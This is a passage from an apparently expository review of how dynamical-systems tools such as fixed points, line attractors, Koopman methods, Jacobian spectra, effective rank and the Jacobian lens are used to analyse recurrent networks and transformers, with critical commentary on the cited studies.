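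Eigenvalues also show how long the network retains information. A deviation shrinks to 37% of its size in $\tau = |1/\ln|\lambda||$ steps. This is about 10 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.9, 100 for 0.99 (since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$) and 1,000 for 0.999, so a small error in an eigenvalue near 1 makes a large difference to the estimate of $\tau$.

An eigenvalue of exactly 1 preserves a deviation indefinitely. In a line attractor, fixed points form a continuous line, with an eigenvalue of 1 along the line and smaller ones in other directions. The network can store a continuous quantity, such as a running total, as the position of its state on the line.

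### Context that selects an input

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) used this analysis in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. They showed two macaque monkeys a cloud of moving coloured dots. Depending on a cue, the monkeys had to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour by looking at one of two targets. The researchers analysed 388 single-unit and 1,014 multi-unit recordings from in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex.

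The monkeys largely ignored the irrelevant property, but Mante and colleagues found no evidence that the brain filters it out before it reaches this area. They then trained an RNN on the task. It reproduced the main features of the recordings, and they could explain its behaviour with a line attractor and what they called a selection vector.

For an eigenvalue near 1, an input $x$ moves the state by $r\,(\ell^\top J_{inp}\,x)$, where the right eigenvector $r$ points along the line attractor. The left eigenvector $\ell$, called the selection vector, determines how much of the input gets stored. As Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) explain in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, the trained network has a different line attractor for each context. In the motion context, the selection vector overlaps strongly with the motion input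 and is nearly orthogonal to the colour input. In the colour context, the overlaps are reversed.

For example, if the motion evidence is 0.5, the colour evidence is −0.3, and selection is perfect, the state moves by 0.5 in the motion context and by −0.3 in the colour context. Motion changes the stored total by 0.5 in the motion context and by 0 in the colour context, so the interaction between context and motion is 0.5. Within each context the inputs add, so the interaction appears only as a difference between the two local linear systems.

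The trained network shows that this mechanism can solve the task, but not that monkeys use it. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted linear models to the prefrontal responses of monkeys. Models in which context changed the recurrent dynamics fit the data as well as models in which it slightly changed the inputs before they reached prefrontal cortex.

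### Counting positive and negative words

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the procedure to language in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. They trained four types of RNN on three datasets to classify reviews as positive or negative. One was a plain (vanilla) RNN. The other three, including the LSTM and the GRU, have gates, which multiply parts of the state by values computed from the state and the input.

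The main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three dimensions captured about 90% of the variance in its states. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve aligned with the direction that determines the output. Positive words pushed the state one way along this curve, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words had little effect. The slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 words, far longer than the average review of about 175. The network essentially kept a count of positive words minus negative ones.

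This mechanism is additive, so it leaves out interactions such as "not bad", as Maheswaranathan and colleagues pointed out. On Yelp, a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a fixed weight and ignores word order, was right 93.4% of the time, while the best RNN, a GRU, reached 95.8%.

The linear approximation was also accurate only over short stretches. Its error was about 10% when it predicted the next state from the true current one, but over many steps the errors accumulated and the predicted path diverged from the true one. The linearised LSTM was a much worse classifier than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse, so the linearised LSTM did badly because of accumulated approximation error, not because the task is too hard for linear models. Although the fixed points explain what the network does with most words, the linearised system can't replace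 it.

### How "not" changes the next word

In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) looked for the missing interactions in the GRU. They began with an artificial language in which one word doubled the value of the next word and another reversed the sign of the next four. In networks trained on this language, ordinary words moved the state along the line attractor, but the two modifiers pushed it off the line. The state stayed off the line for exactly as long as the modifier was meant to apply, and during that time words had different effects than they did on the line.

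In the earlier "not good" example, "good" would move the state by 2 when the state is on the line, but by −1 when "not" has just moved it off the line. The difference of −3 is the interaction, and it appears in the network as a change in the input Jacobian.

To find modifiers in the Yelp network, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the input Jacobian. The largest changes came from words such as "not", "never" and "very", and from less obvious ones such as "zero" and "five", which matter before "stars". Two dimensions captured 96.2% of the variance in where the modifiers pushed the state. The deflections faded with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words in these two dimensions, so "not" affects only the next few words.

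They could also write the interaction almost entirely as products:

$$J_{inp}(h) \approx J_{inp}(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \big[(h - h^*)^\top m_p\big]\,A_p.$$

Here $m_p$ is a direction off the line and $A_p$ is a fixed matrix that describes how a deflection in that direction changes the effect of each word. One such term explained 83% of the variation in the input Jacobian across modifiers, two explained 96% and three 98%. As in a bilinear layer, the strength of the interaction is proportional to the deflection. If half the deflection fades with each word, the −3 for "not good" becomes −1.5 when a neutral word comes between "not" and "good".

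Two tests support this account. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the off-line component from the state at every step, the network lost its sensitivity to context but still counted ordinary words. They also added decaying modifiers to a bag-of-words model, along with extra weight for words near the start and end of a review, which the GRU also emphasises. This raised the model's accuracy from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. However, two models can reach similar accuracy for different reasons, so a stricter test would check whether they make the same mistakes on the same reviews.

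### When fixed points mislead

A search may return states that move slowly but are not fixed. For example, the update $h + h^2 + 0.01$ has no fixed point, because every step raises $h$ by at least 0.01. A state that starts at −0.5 takes 27 steps to pass 0.5, and it spends 15 of them between −0.1 and 0.1. Such a slow point can serve as a temporary memory. The update's slope at zero is exactly 1, so someone who looked only at the eigenvalue would mistake the slow point for a permanent memory. Maheswaranathan and colleagues accepted only states with $q$ below $10^{-8}$ (after dividing by the number of units), which would exclude the slow point, where $q$ is $10^{-4}$. A threshold above $10^{-4}$ would keep it, and the linear rule would then have to include the remaining drift.

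Fixed points also depend on the input. With a constant input of 1, the one-bit memory has a single fixed point, at about 0.99, so the network ends up there whichever value it had stored. In the task with the dots, the cue is constant throughout a trial, so researchers can search for fixed points separately for each cue. When a network reads a review, it receives a different word at every step and never receives the zero input for which the fixed points were computed. Maheswaranathan and colleagues checked that the states settled within a few steps when the input stopped, which suggests that the network usually stays near its fixed points. They also linearised around the average word instead of zero and found the same results, but the average word was almost zero anyway.

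A recurrent network can store a memory without a stable fixed point. For example, the update $-\tanh(1.5h)$ alternates between 0.86 and −0.86, and whether the positive value falls on even or odd steps can store a bit. A fixed-point search finds only the unstable state at zero. Searching for states that repeat every two updates would find this memory, but that requires suspecting a cycle and guessing its length.

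The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies linearisation near a fixed point, provided that no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. An ideal line attractor violates this condition, so the theorem does not cover it. According to Smith and colleagues, this has not caused major problems in practice.

### Switching between linear models

One linear model is rarely accurate everywhere, so a natural remedy is to switch between several. The model used at each step is usually the linearization around the fixed point nearest to the current state. This choice is somewhat arbitrary, and errors still build up over time.

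Smith and colleagues train the switching model together with the RNN. A small network takes the current state and outputs a point to linearise around, and the switching model then computes its next state using the RNN's Jacobians at that point. Training penalises points that aren't close to fixed points, and it also penalises any gap between the switching model's states and the RNN's. The switching model can use any number of points, including a continuous line of them.

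They compared this with the standard method on a version of the task with the dots and on a task that required remembering three bits. The switching model had lower error on both, even though it ran whole trials on its own, while the standard method only predicted one step ahead from the RNN's true state.

However, training the two together can change the RNN. On the three-bit task, the jointly trained network had eight nearly stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits, while a network trained without the switching model had a different arrangement. When Smith and colleagues started joint training from the second network's weights, its fixed points changed to the eight-point arrangement. The switching model therefore explains the retrained network rather than the original, much as analyzing the weights of a converted SwiGLU model explains the converted model. Freezing the RNN and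 training only the network that proposes points would avoid this problem. If the error then stays high, the original computation probably doesn't reduce to switching between linear systems.

### Koopman methods

Koopman methods look for quantities that evolve linearly even though the state does not. Suppose a state has three entries that change at each step by

$$u \to 0.9u, \qquad v \to 0.8v, \qquad w \to 0.5w + uv.$$

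The product $uv$ makes this system nonlinear. But each update multiplies $uv$ by 0.72, so if we track $u$, $v$, $w$ and $uv$ as four separate quantities, every update is linear. Most nonlinear systems need infinitely many such quantities, so researchers keep a finite number and accept an approximation. A linear model of this kind still contains the interaction, because some of the quantities it tracks, such as $uv$, are nonlinear functions of the original variables.

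Dabholkar and Barak (2025) use the idea to find the boundaries between stable states in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*. In the one-bit memory the boundary is a single point, which the search finds as an unstable fixed point. In a larger network it is a surface, and a few fixed points reveal little about its shape. Dabholkar and Barak train a neural network to compute a quantity $\psi$ that grows exponentially as the system runs,

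$$\psi(h(t)) = \psi(h(0))\,e^{\lambda t}, \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

A state on the boundary never leaves it, so $\psi$ must be zero there. On either side, $\psi$ grows as the state approaches a stable point.

In an RNN with 64 units trained to remember one bit, the zeros of $\psi$ closely matched the boundary found by simulation. Dabholkar and Barak also used $\psi$ to find a small push that would flip the memory, and it was smaller than the push needed in the direction of the other stable state. The method also found the boundary in a system that has only cycles and no fixed points.

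Any two pushes that cross the boundary only when combined will interact. A function can satisfy the growth equation and still be zero throughout a region instead of only on the boundary. To prevent this, Dabholkar and Barak add a penalty that favours functions with opposite signs on the two sides of the boundary. For networks with several boundaries or many dimensions, they also use simulations to locate a few boundary points before training.

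### Comparing two networks

The same theory offers a way to test whether two networks compute in the same way, even if their units have nothing in common. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, has three steps:

1. Record each network's states over time, and join each state with several earlier ones into a longer vector. Compress these vectors to a smaller number of dimensions.
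2. For each network, fit the matrix $A$ that best predicts the next compressed vector from the current one.
3. Rotate or reflect one network's coordinates to make the two matrices as similar as possible, and report the remaining difference, $\min_C \lVert A_x - CA_yC^{-1}\rVert$, where $C$ ranges over the orthogonal matrices.

In *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) make this practical for large collections of networks. They choose the number of dimensions automatically by estimating which ones are mostly noise, and they use faster methods for the last step. In a test on a three-dimensional system observed through 128 noisy measurements, their procedure found the correct number of dimensions when the noise was moderate. They also report that the distance stays the same when a ring of fixed points is merely deformed, but changes when the ring becomes a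 line.

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) argue in *Beyond DSA* that a small DSA distance doesn't show that two systems are the same, and a large one doesn't show that they differ. They instead use conjugacy as the standard: two systems $f$ and $g$ are conjugate if some one-to-one relabelling $h$ of the states turns one into the other, so that $h(f(x)) = g(h(x))$ for every state $x$. DSA allows any rotation of the fitted coordinates, even one that no relabelling of states could produce.

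The false matches can occur even with perfect data. One example is a system whose state is an endless sequence of symbols that shifts one place at each step. Its fixed points are the constant sequences, so it has two fixed points with two symbols and three with three. No relabelling of states can therefore match the two versions, but a rotation in infinitely many dimensions makes their Koopman descriptions identical.

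Godara and colleagues demonstrated the false differences by comparing simple one-dimensional systems with relabelled copies of themselves. With delayed states, as in ordinary DSA, the rescaled distance rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the relabelling became more distorted. Their alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis, searches only over transformations that come from relabellings, and its distance stayed below about 0.08.

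However, they had given their method a family of relabellings that contained the right one. For two trained networks with hundreds of units, nobody knows the right family in advance. Conjugate systems can also have different time constants. The systems $x \to 0.5x$ and $x \to 0.8x$ are conjugate for positive $x$ under the relabelling $h(x) = x^{0.32}$, yet the first has a time constant of 1.4 steps and the second 4.5. Allowing only smooth relabellings with smooth inverses would rule this out, because these preserve the eigenvalues at a fixed point. Showing that two networks retain information for equally long therefore requires either a relabelling of this kind or a direct comparison of eigenvalues.

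### One solution or many?

If every network trained on a task ended up with the same fixed points, an explanation of one would apply to all of them. Among the studies above, the best evidence for this comes from the sentiment networks, where Maheswaranathan and colleagues found line attractors across four architectures and three datasets. They called the similarity "surprising near-universality". Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel give a theoretical reason to expect some agreement in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (2024). They consider a system that receives noisy evidence about hidden quantities and must answer several yes-or-no questions about them, each with a linear boundary. If the system estimates the probability of every answer optimally, and the questions cover all the quantities, its state must contain the best estimate of each quantity. The RNNs they trained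 on two such quantities stored the estimates in a two-dimensional continuous attractor, the equivalent of a line attractor for a pair of numbers.

But this theorem constrains what information a network stores, not how the network stores or updates that information. Vafidis and colleagues found similar representations in transformers, which have no recurrent update.

Even the sentiment networks differ in how they handle context. The gated networks all responded similarly to modifiers, but the vanilla RNN treated "awesome" much the same with or without "not" before it, and shuffling the words barely affected its accuracy. On Yelp, it also had an unstable oscillation that the others lacked. Comparing only the line attractors would suggest that all these networks had learned the same solution.

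The three-bit memory is a clearer example of variation, because both networks were GRUs that learned the same task but had different fixed points. However, one of them was trained with the additional objective, so this doesn't show how much ordinary training runs differ.

The evidence fits a limited form of universality. To keep a running total, a network must store a slowly changing quantity, and a line attractor is a natural way to do that. Remembering three bits only requires eight distinguishable states, which a network can arrange in many ways. How one input changes the effect of another seems to vary more across networks than how they store information, so researchers need to check it in each network.

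## Treating a transformer's layers as steps in time

A transformer has no single update rule that it applies over and over, but its layers do update a running state. Each block $\ell$, an attention layer followed by an MLP layer, adds something to the residual stream:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell).$$

A transformer layer looks like one step of a dynamical system, with depth in place of time. Several researchers have therefore applied tools used on recurrent networks to transformers, mainly to study how a small change at one layer grows, shrinks or changes direction on its way to the output.

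The analogy is loose. The function $f_\ell$ differs from layer to layer, so layer 11 may change a state that layer 10 leaves unchanged. There are also few steps (32 in Llama 3.1 8B), whereas ideas such as stability describe what happens after very many. Attention also makes a layer's update to one token's vector depend on the vectors of earlier tokens. The full state is therefore the set of all the tokens' vectors, and one token's path through the layers is only part of it.

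Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, followed such paths in Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. They recorded the last token's vector before every attention layer and every MLP layer, 64 snapshots in all. Most coordinates were strongly correlated from one snapshot to the next, with correlations above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. Some of this correlation is expected because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it.

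They also plotted each coordinate against its own rate of change across layers. The coordinates made about 10.7 rotations on average, compared with almost none when the layer order was shuffled. The paper likens the paths to unstable periodic orbits. But the loops don't imply that the network returns to an earlier state, because anything that rises and falls traces loops on such a plot. It moves right while its rate of change is positive and left while the rate is negative.

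In another experiment, on a single prompt, they moved the activations to various points in a two-dimensional projection. The path tended to return towards its original course after moves at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often ended far from it after moves at layers 0 and 31. This suggests that the middle of the network partly corrects such changes, although a path can return in two dimensions and still differ in the other 4,094.

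### Eigenvalues, singular values and effective rank

The Jacobian of a block is $J_\ell = I + \partial f_\ell/\partial h_\ell$, where the identity matrix $I$ comes from the part of the stream that passes through unchanged. A small change at the input of layer $\ell$ reaches the end of an $L$-layer model multiplied by

$$P_\ell = J_{L-1}\cdots J_{\ell+1}J_\ell.$$

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a direction that it doesn't turn. A pair of complex eigenvalues describes a plane in which the matrix both rotates and scales. A singular value is the factor by which the matrix stretches an input direction *whatever* direction comes out. The two can be very different. For example,

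$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has two eigenvalues of 0.5, which suggests that every change shrinks, but its singular values are about 4.06 and 0.06. If we start with a change of $(0, 1)$ and apply $A$ repeatedly, the change has a length of 4.0 after one step, 4.0 after two, 2.0 after four and 0.08 after ten. The eigenvalues are right about the long run and wrong about the first few steps.

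Matrices like $A$ are non-normal, which means they don't have a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other. The Henrici departure is one measure of this. It compares the squared size of the whole matrix with that of its eigenvalues, and is 0 for a normal matrix and 0.98 for $A$.

Eigenvalues are even less informative when the matrix changes at every step. Consider

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

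All eigenvalues of $B$ and $C$ are zero, and applying either matrix twice reduces any change to zero. But applying $B$ and then $C$ multiplies a change along the first axis by 4. The singular values of the product $P_\ell$ therefore indicate a transformer's sensitivity better than the eigenvalues of its layers do.

The finite-time Lyapunov exponent converts each of those singular values $s$ into an average growth rate over $T$ layers, $\chi = \frac{1}{T}\ln s$. If a direction grows 20-fold over 32 layers, its exponent is 0.094, or about 10% growth per layer. The ordinary Lyapunov exponent is the limit of this rate over infinitely many steps, so it isn't defined for a network with 32 layers.

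Effective rank estimates how many directions matter. It turns the singular values $\sigma_i$ into shares $p_i = \sigma_i^2/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$ and computes

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

The effective rank is $n$ if $n$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and it is close to 1 if one singular value is much larger than all the others.

### The Jacobians of three trained models

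In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every block in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 Wikipedia samples. For OLMo they also used the randomly initialised network, which helps to separate what the model learned from what its architecture produces without training.

They describe these Jacobians as exact, which is true of the calculation they ran. But they passed each block only the last token's vector. With one token, the attention weight is always 1, so the query-key product and the softmax have no effect. The Jacobians therefore leave out two of the transformer's four nonlinear operations, along with all influence between tokens.

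About 98% of the eigenvalues were complex, and Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers send information through rotations at every depth. However, a random matrix of the same size (4,096 by 4,096) has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% are complex. One would therefore expect a figure of about 98% even without any learned structure.

The change in non-normality with depth is more informative. Fernando and Guitchounts took the 64 input directions that each layer stretches most and measured their overlap with the corresponding output directions. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama, it rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29, while the Henrici departure fell from 0.91 to 0.47. The early layers therefore turn a change along one set of directions into a change along another. The paper calls them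 "near-pure rotators", which is less accurate because a pure rotation is a normal matrix and has a departure of 0.

Late layers look nearly symmetric mainly because they change their input little. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity from each Jacobian, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 at every depth, and the size of the remainder fell with depth from 96% to 52% of the full Jacobian's. Training made OLMo's layers less symmetric, especially the early and middle ones. The middle and late layers were almost perfectly symmetric before training (0.95 and 0.98) and less so afterward (0.65 and 0.86).

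### A bottleneck, and what causes it

The main result is that the product of all the layers has a low effective rank. In Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the product of all 32 layers. For the product of Gemma's 42 layers, it was 5.9. In OLMo, the effective rank of the full product fell from about 326 before training to 42 after it, so the low rank is largely learned.

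The paper describes the fall in OLMo's effective rank as two orders of magnitude, but a fall from 326 to 42 is a factor of about eight. Two orders of magnitude would fit a comparison with a single untrained layer, whose effective rank was about 4,006. However, to save computation, Fernando and Guitchounts kept only the 512 largest singular values when they calculated 436 and 326. This capped both numbers at 512, so the real falls may be larger than reported.

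To find the cause, they split each Jacobian into its eigenvalues and a non-normal remainder, using the Schur decomposition $J = Q(\Lambda + N)Q^*$. $\Lambda$ holds the eigenvalues, $N$ has nonzero entries only above the diagonal, and $Q$ is a change of axes that preserves lengths. The matrix $A$ above is already in this form, and the 4 is the only nonzero entry of $N$. Setting the 4 to zero leaves the eigenvalues at 0.5 and raises the effective rank from almost exactly 1 to 2.

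They did the same to every layer, using Jacobians averaged over the samples, and recomputed the effective rank of the product:

| Model | $N$ removed | $N$ as trained | $N$ doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

In untrained OLMo, the same changes made almost no difference. Replacing $N$ with random numbers of the same total size raised Llama's effective rank to 216, so the size of $N$ doesn't explain the effect. Keeping $N$ but using random axes gave effective ranks of 16.5 in Llama and 305 in OLMo. The bottleneck therefore depends on the form of the non-normal part, and in OLMo also on the axes learned in training.

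This is good evidence about the linearised layers. It doesn't establish the paper's suggestion that the non-normal part is essential to the model's computation, because nobody ran the language model with the altered layers. Even in Llama's linearised layers, removing $N$ raised the effective rank to only 45, so the eigenvalues must account for part of the narrowing.

### Does effective rank limit the number of features?

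Fernando and Guitchounts say that the bottleneck sets an upper bound on how many independent features a forward pass can carry from input to output. Ordinary rank would set such a bound for very small changes to the input, but effective rank doesn't. Suppose a Jacobian has one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1. Its rank is 100, and changes along ninety-nine of the directions pass through at their original size. But the largest singular value accounts for 100/199 of the sum of squares, so the effective rank is only about 20. If the largest singular value is 30 instead, the effective rank falls to 2.2, even though the other ninety-nine are unchanged.

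An effective rank of 6.7 therefore means that a few directions are amplified far more than the rest. Whether the weaker directions still matter depends on how the output layer uses them and how large the natural changes along them are.

The bound would also apply to only one state at a time. A network that passes on seven features in one context and seven others in the next could use hundreds in total. Shafran and Geva found that the most influential directions vary with the context, which makes this plausible in practice. Since sparse features can share dimensions, even if the limit on dimensions held, it wouldn't directly limit the number of features.

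### Which coordinates get amplified

Fernando and Guitchounts also asked whether the coordinates of the residual stream form groups. They linked each coordinate to the 20 others whose activations correlated with it most strongly, then used a community-detection algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups. These groups accounted for more of each Jacobian than random groups of the same sizes, but this was also true at every layer of untrained OLMo, so it isn't evidence of learned organisation.

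Training did change how much OLMo's layers amplified coordinates whose links spread across several groups. Before training, none of the 32 layers amplified these significantly more than coordinates linked mostly within one group. Partway through training 14 layers did, and by the end 24 did. In Gemma, the effect was positive in 4 of 42 layers and negative in 13. The share of layers with a significant effect also depends heavily on the grouping algorithm, ranging from 3% to 50% in Llama. The larger problem for explaining interactions is that the links are correlations in the data, which don't show that two coordinates interact.

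### Detached Jacobians

An ordinary Jacobian describes small changes from a state and doesn't reproduce the output itself. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) introduced a version that does. The method exploits the fact that attention, normalisation and gated activation functions all have the form $A(x)\,x$, a matrix that depends on the input times the input. Golden runs the model once, freezes every $A(x)$ at its value for that text, and takes the derivative of what is left. This gives one matrix $J_i^+$ for each token's embedding $x_i$, and the output is

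$$y = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i.$$

Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a later version of the work, reports relative errors below $10^{-13}$ for models up to Qwen 3 14B.

The method is exact by construction, so its accuracy doesn't mean that the model is almost linear. It holds only for the text at which the matrices were frozen, and Golden notes that it fails even for nearby inputs.

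Freezing also hides interactions. Suppose a gated unit computes $x_1x_2$, with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$. If we treat $x_1$ as the gate and freeze it, the detached Jacobian is $(0, 3)$, and multiplying it by the input gives the correct output, 6. But it also implies that $x_1$ has no effect, even though setting $x_1$ to zero would make the output zero. Freezing $x_2$ instead gives $(2, 0)$, which also reconstructs the output exactly but attributes all of it to $x_1$. The ordinary Jacobian, $(2, 3)$, shows both dependencies but gives 12 when multiplied by the input. The SwiGLU layers in many language models allow the same choice of which factor to freeze, so exact reconstruction is not a reason to prefer either attribution.

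The detached Jacobian is more useful for suggesting what a prediction depends on. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Golden decomposed the matrix for each token into singular vectors and matched the vectors to words. The strongest input directions corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the strongest output directions to candidate next words such as "most" and "first". Golden also used parts of these linear maps to insert concepts into unrelated text, which is better evidence than the word lists that the directions affect the model.

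Fernando and Guitchounts report that Golden's matrices for Llama 3.2 3B have a stable rank of about 1 to 3, and they take the agreement with their own low numbers as strong evidence for a bottleneck. But stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, has the same weakness as effective rank. It is 1.99 for the matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1.

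### The Jacobian lens

The studies above describe how a model responds to one text at a time, or summarise that response as a number. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 to find directions that have similar effects across many texts. They argued that these directions behave like a "global workspace", an idea from theories of consciousness in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes.

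Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, define the lens as follows:

1. Choose a layer $\ell$ and a token position $t$, and compute the Jacobian of the final-layer vector $\tau$ tokens later with respect to the vector at $\ell$ and $t$.
2. Average this over $\tau = 1, \dots, H$, and then over many texts and positions, to obtain one matrix $J_H(\ell)$ for the layer.
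3. To read a state $h$, multiply it by $J_H(\ell)$ and convert the result into word probabilities with the model's own output layer.

These Jacobians include attention, so they cover the influence between tokens that the single-token calculation leaves out.

Ostrow and colleagues object that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. For example, if the layers stretch the first direction by 10 and the second by 1 in half of all texts, and do the reverse in the other half, the effective rank is about 1.06 in every text. The average Jacobian stretches both directions by 5.5 and has an effective rank of 2, so it doesn't show the bottleneck. They compared 768 individual Jacobians with their average in each of four language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and the average had clearly different singular values. The objection also applies to the eigenvalues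 and the Schur test in Fernando and Guitchounts's study, because both were computed from averaged Jacobians.

What survives the averaging? For any input direction $v$ of length 1, Ostrow and colleagues split the size of the lens's response into three factors:

$$\lVert J_H v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the response. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is 1 if the response points the same way at every later token, and falls towards 0 if responses at different tokens cancel. The context coherence $\rho_c$ measures the same thing across texts. Suppose one direction always produces a response of size 1, and another produces a response of size 3 that is positive in 60% of texts and negative in 40%. If neither response varies between tokens within a text, the lens gives the first direction a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.6.

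The formula holds by definition, so Ostrow and colleagues tested whether its factors predict the lens's results. They trained two-layer transformers on synthetic sequences governed by three hidden quantities whose behaviour they could control. When they varied how long each quantity persisted, the lens ranked the quantities in the predicted order. When they varied how quickly each one cycled, the predicted order appeared in every training run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. They acknowledge that they tested only toy models.

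The third experiment shows that the lens can miss a feature whose effect changes sign with context. Each token displayed a hidden state either correctly or inverted, and a key in the previous token determined which. When inversion is as likely as not, the displayed state and the key interact completely, as in an exclusive OR, so neither predicts the hidden state alone but together they determine it. In the ideal statistical solution, the effect of the displayed state is positive half the time and negative half the time, so it averages to zero and the lens gives it no weight. The trained transformers gave the displayed state more weight than the ideal solution did, which Ostrow and colleagues suggest may reflect a bias towards information that doesn't depend on context.

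A bias towards steady directions also explains some of the original findings. Ostrow and colleagues report that the lens's directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations. This is compatible with their theory, because a direction can have consistent effects without varying much. They add that when Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to concentrate on one thing while solving an unrelated problem, the lens picked up what Claude had been asked to concentrate on, which should stay constant from token to token. This means the lens would be biased towards stable, widely usable information in any network that has some, but it doesn't settle whether the directions form a workspace.

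To capture faster-changing information, Ostrow and colleagues propose weighting the later tokens by a wave, $e^{-i\omega\tau}$, before averaging. In the toy models, changing the frequency $\omega$ revealed quantities that cycled at matching speeds. The method still averages over texts, so it doesn't recover effects that reverse with context.

### Is chain-of-thought reasoning chaotic?

Generated tokens can also be treated as steps in time. A language model adds each token it generates to its input and applies the same function again, so small differences can build up over hundreds of steps. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) argue that this process shows signs of chaos in models that write out their reasoning.

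A chaotic system stays within bounds, but arbitrarily small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Jaca and colleagues made tiny changes to the prompt embeddings of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and always let it choose the most probable token. In about 90% of pairs, the original and altered runs began with identical text, and the difference between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the texts quickly diverged.

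This is sensitivity, but not the smooth exponential growth that defines chaos. Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that exponential curves generally fit their data poorly and that the jumps prevent a reliable estimate of the Lyapunov exponent. Choosing the most probable token acts as a threshold, which can separate nearby states without chaos. For example, the one-bit memory from the previous section sends 0.1 and −0.1 to opposite ends, where they stay. For a response of fixed length, a small enough change will also leave every token unchanged, barring exact ties and rounding errors.

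The threshold does create interactions. Suppose the most probable token leads the runner-up by 0.03 in logits, and two small changes each reduce that lead by 0.02. Neither change alone alters the text, but together they switch the token and the text that follows. The effects of the two changes on the logits simply add, so the interaction comes entirely from the choice of token.

Jaca and colleagues also tested how a difference in the prompt reaches later text by limiting how many tokens back the model could attend. With very short windows the texts diverged almost at once, with medium ones they never diverged, and with long ones they diverged after a delay. In the medium case, the altered prompt had left the window before any token changed. The experiment confirms that attention carries the difference forward, and this doesn't require chaos either.

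The other evidence is at most suggestive. Plots of when the hidden states return close to earlier values resemble those of known chaotic systems, and last-layer states occupy far fewer dimensions than the model has. But the estimated dimension depends on the distance measure, and Jaca and colleagues don't treat it as a precise value. All the results on generated text come from one model, so they can't show whether written-out reasoning makes a model more sensitive.

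The same study measured how changes pass through the layers. Every attention and MLP layer can amplify changes in some direction. Normalisation removes the part of a change that points along the state and divides the rest by the state's size. Overall, changes grew in the first few layers, levelled off and shrank near the end. In the middle layers, the response was nearly proportional to the size of the initial change, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 (1 would be exactly proportional). Changes this small are well within the range where the Jacobian is accurate, so they are too small to reveal much interaction.

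### From sensitivity to interactions

A Jacobian at a single state can't show interactions, and neither can the singular values or effective rank computed from it. For example, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 + 5x_1x_2$ have the same Jacobian at zero, but only the second has an interaction.

Singular vectors also do not identify individual features. If two features change an output by 3 and 4 units, the Jacobian has a single singular value of 5, and its input direction is a mixture of the two features, $(0.6, 0.8)$. Golden and the Jacobian lens label a direction by matching it to words, but the label can describe the whole mixture or only its largest part.

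Measuring interactions rather than sensitivity requires comparing Jacobians at different states. Let $J$ be the Jacobian with a feature off and $J'$ the Jacobian with it on. Then $(J' - J)\,d$ shows how the feature changes the effect of a small step along another feature's direction $d$. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did essentially this when they measured how "not" changes a recurrent network's response to the next word. In a transformer, the directions $d$ could come from an SAE, and the Jacobian would have to include attention to the rest of the text. The strongest feature pairs would also need testing with finite ablations, since derivatives miss any interaction that appears only past a threshold.

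## Testing an explanation, and the small networks explained in full

An explanation of how features interact is a hypothesis until someone tests it, whichever method produced it. Four common kinds of test, from weakest to strongest, are predicting what an intervention will do, showing that the named parts are sufficient and necessary for the behaviour, matching the network's internal states to the variables of an algorithm, and using the explanation to prove a bound on the network's performance. A standard test case is a small network that adds two numbers modulo a fixed number.

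### Why adding angles needs products

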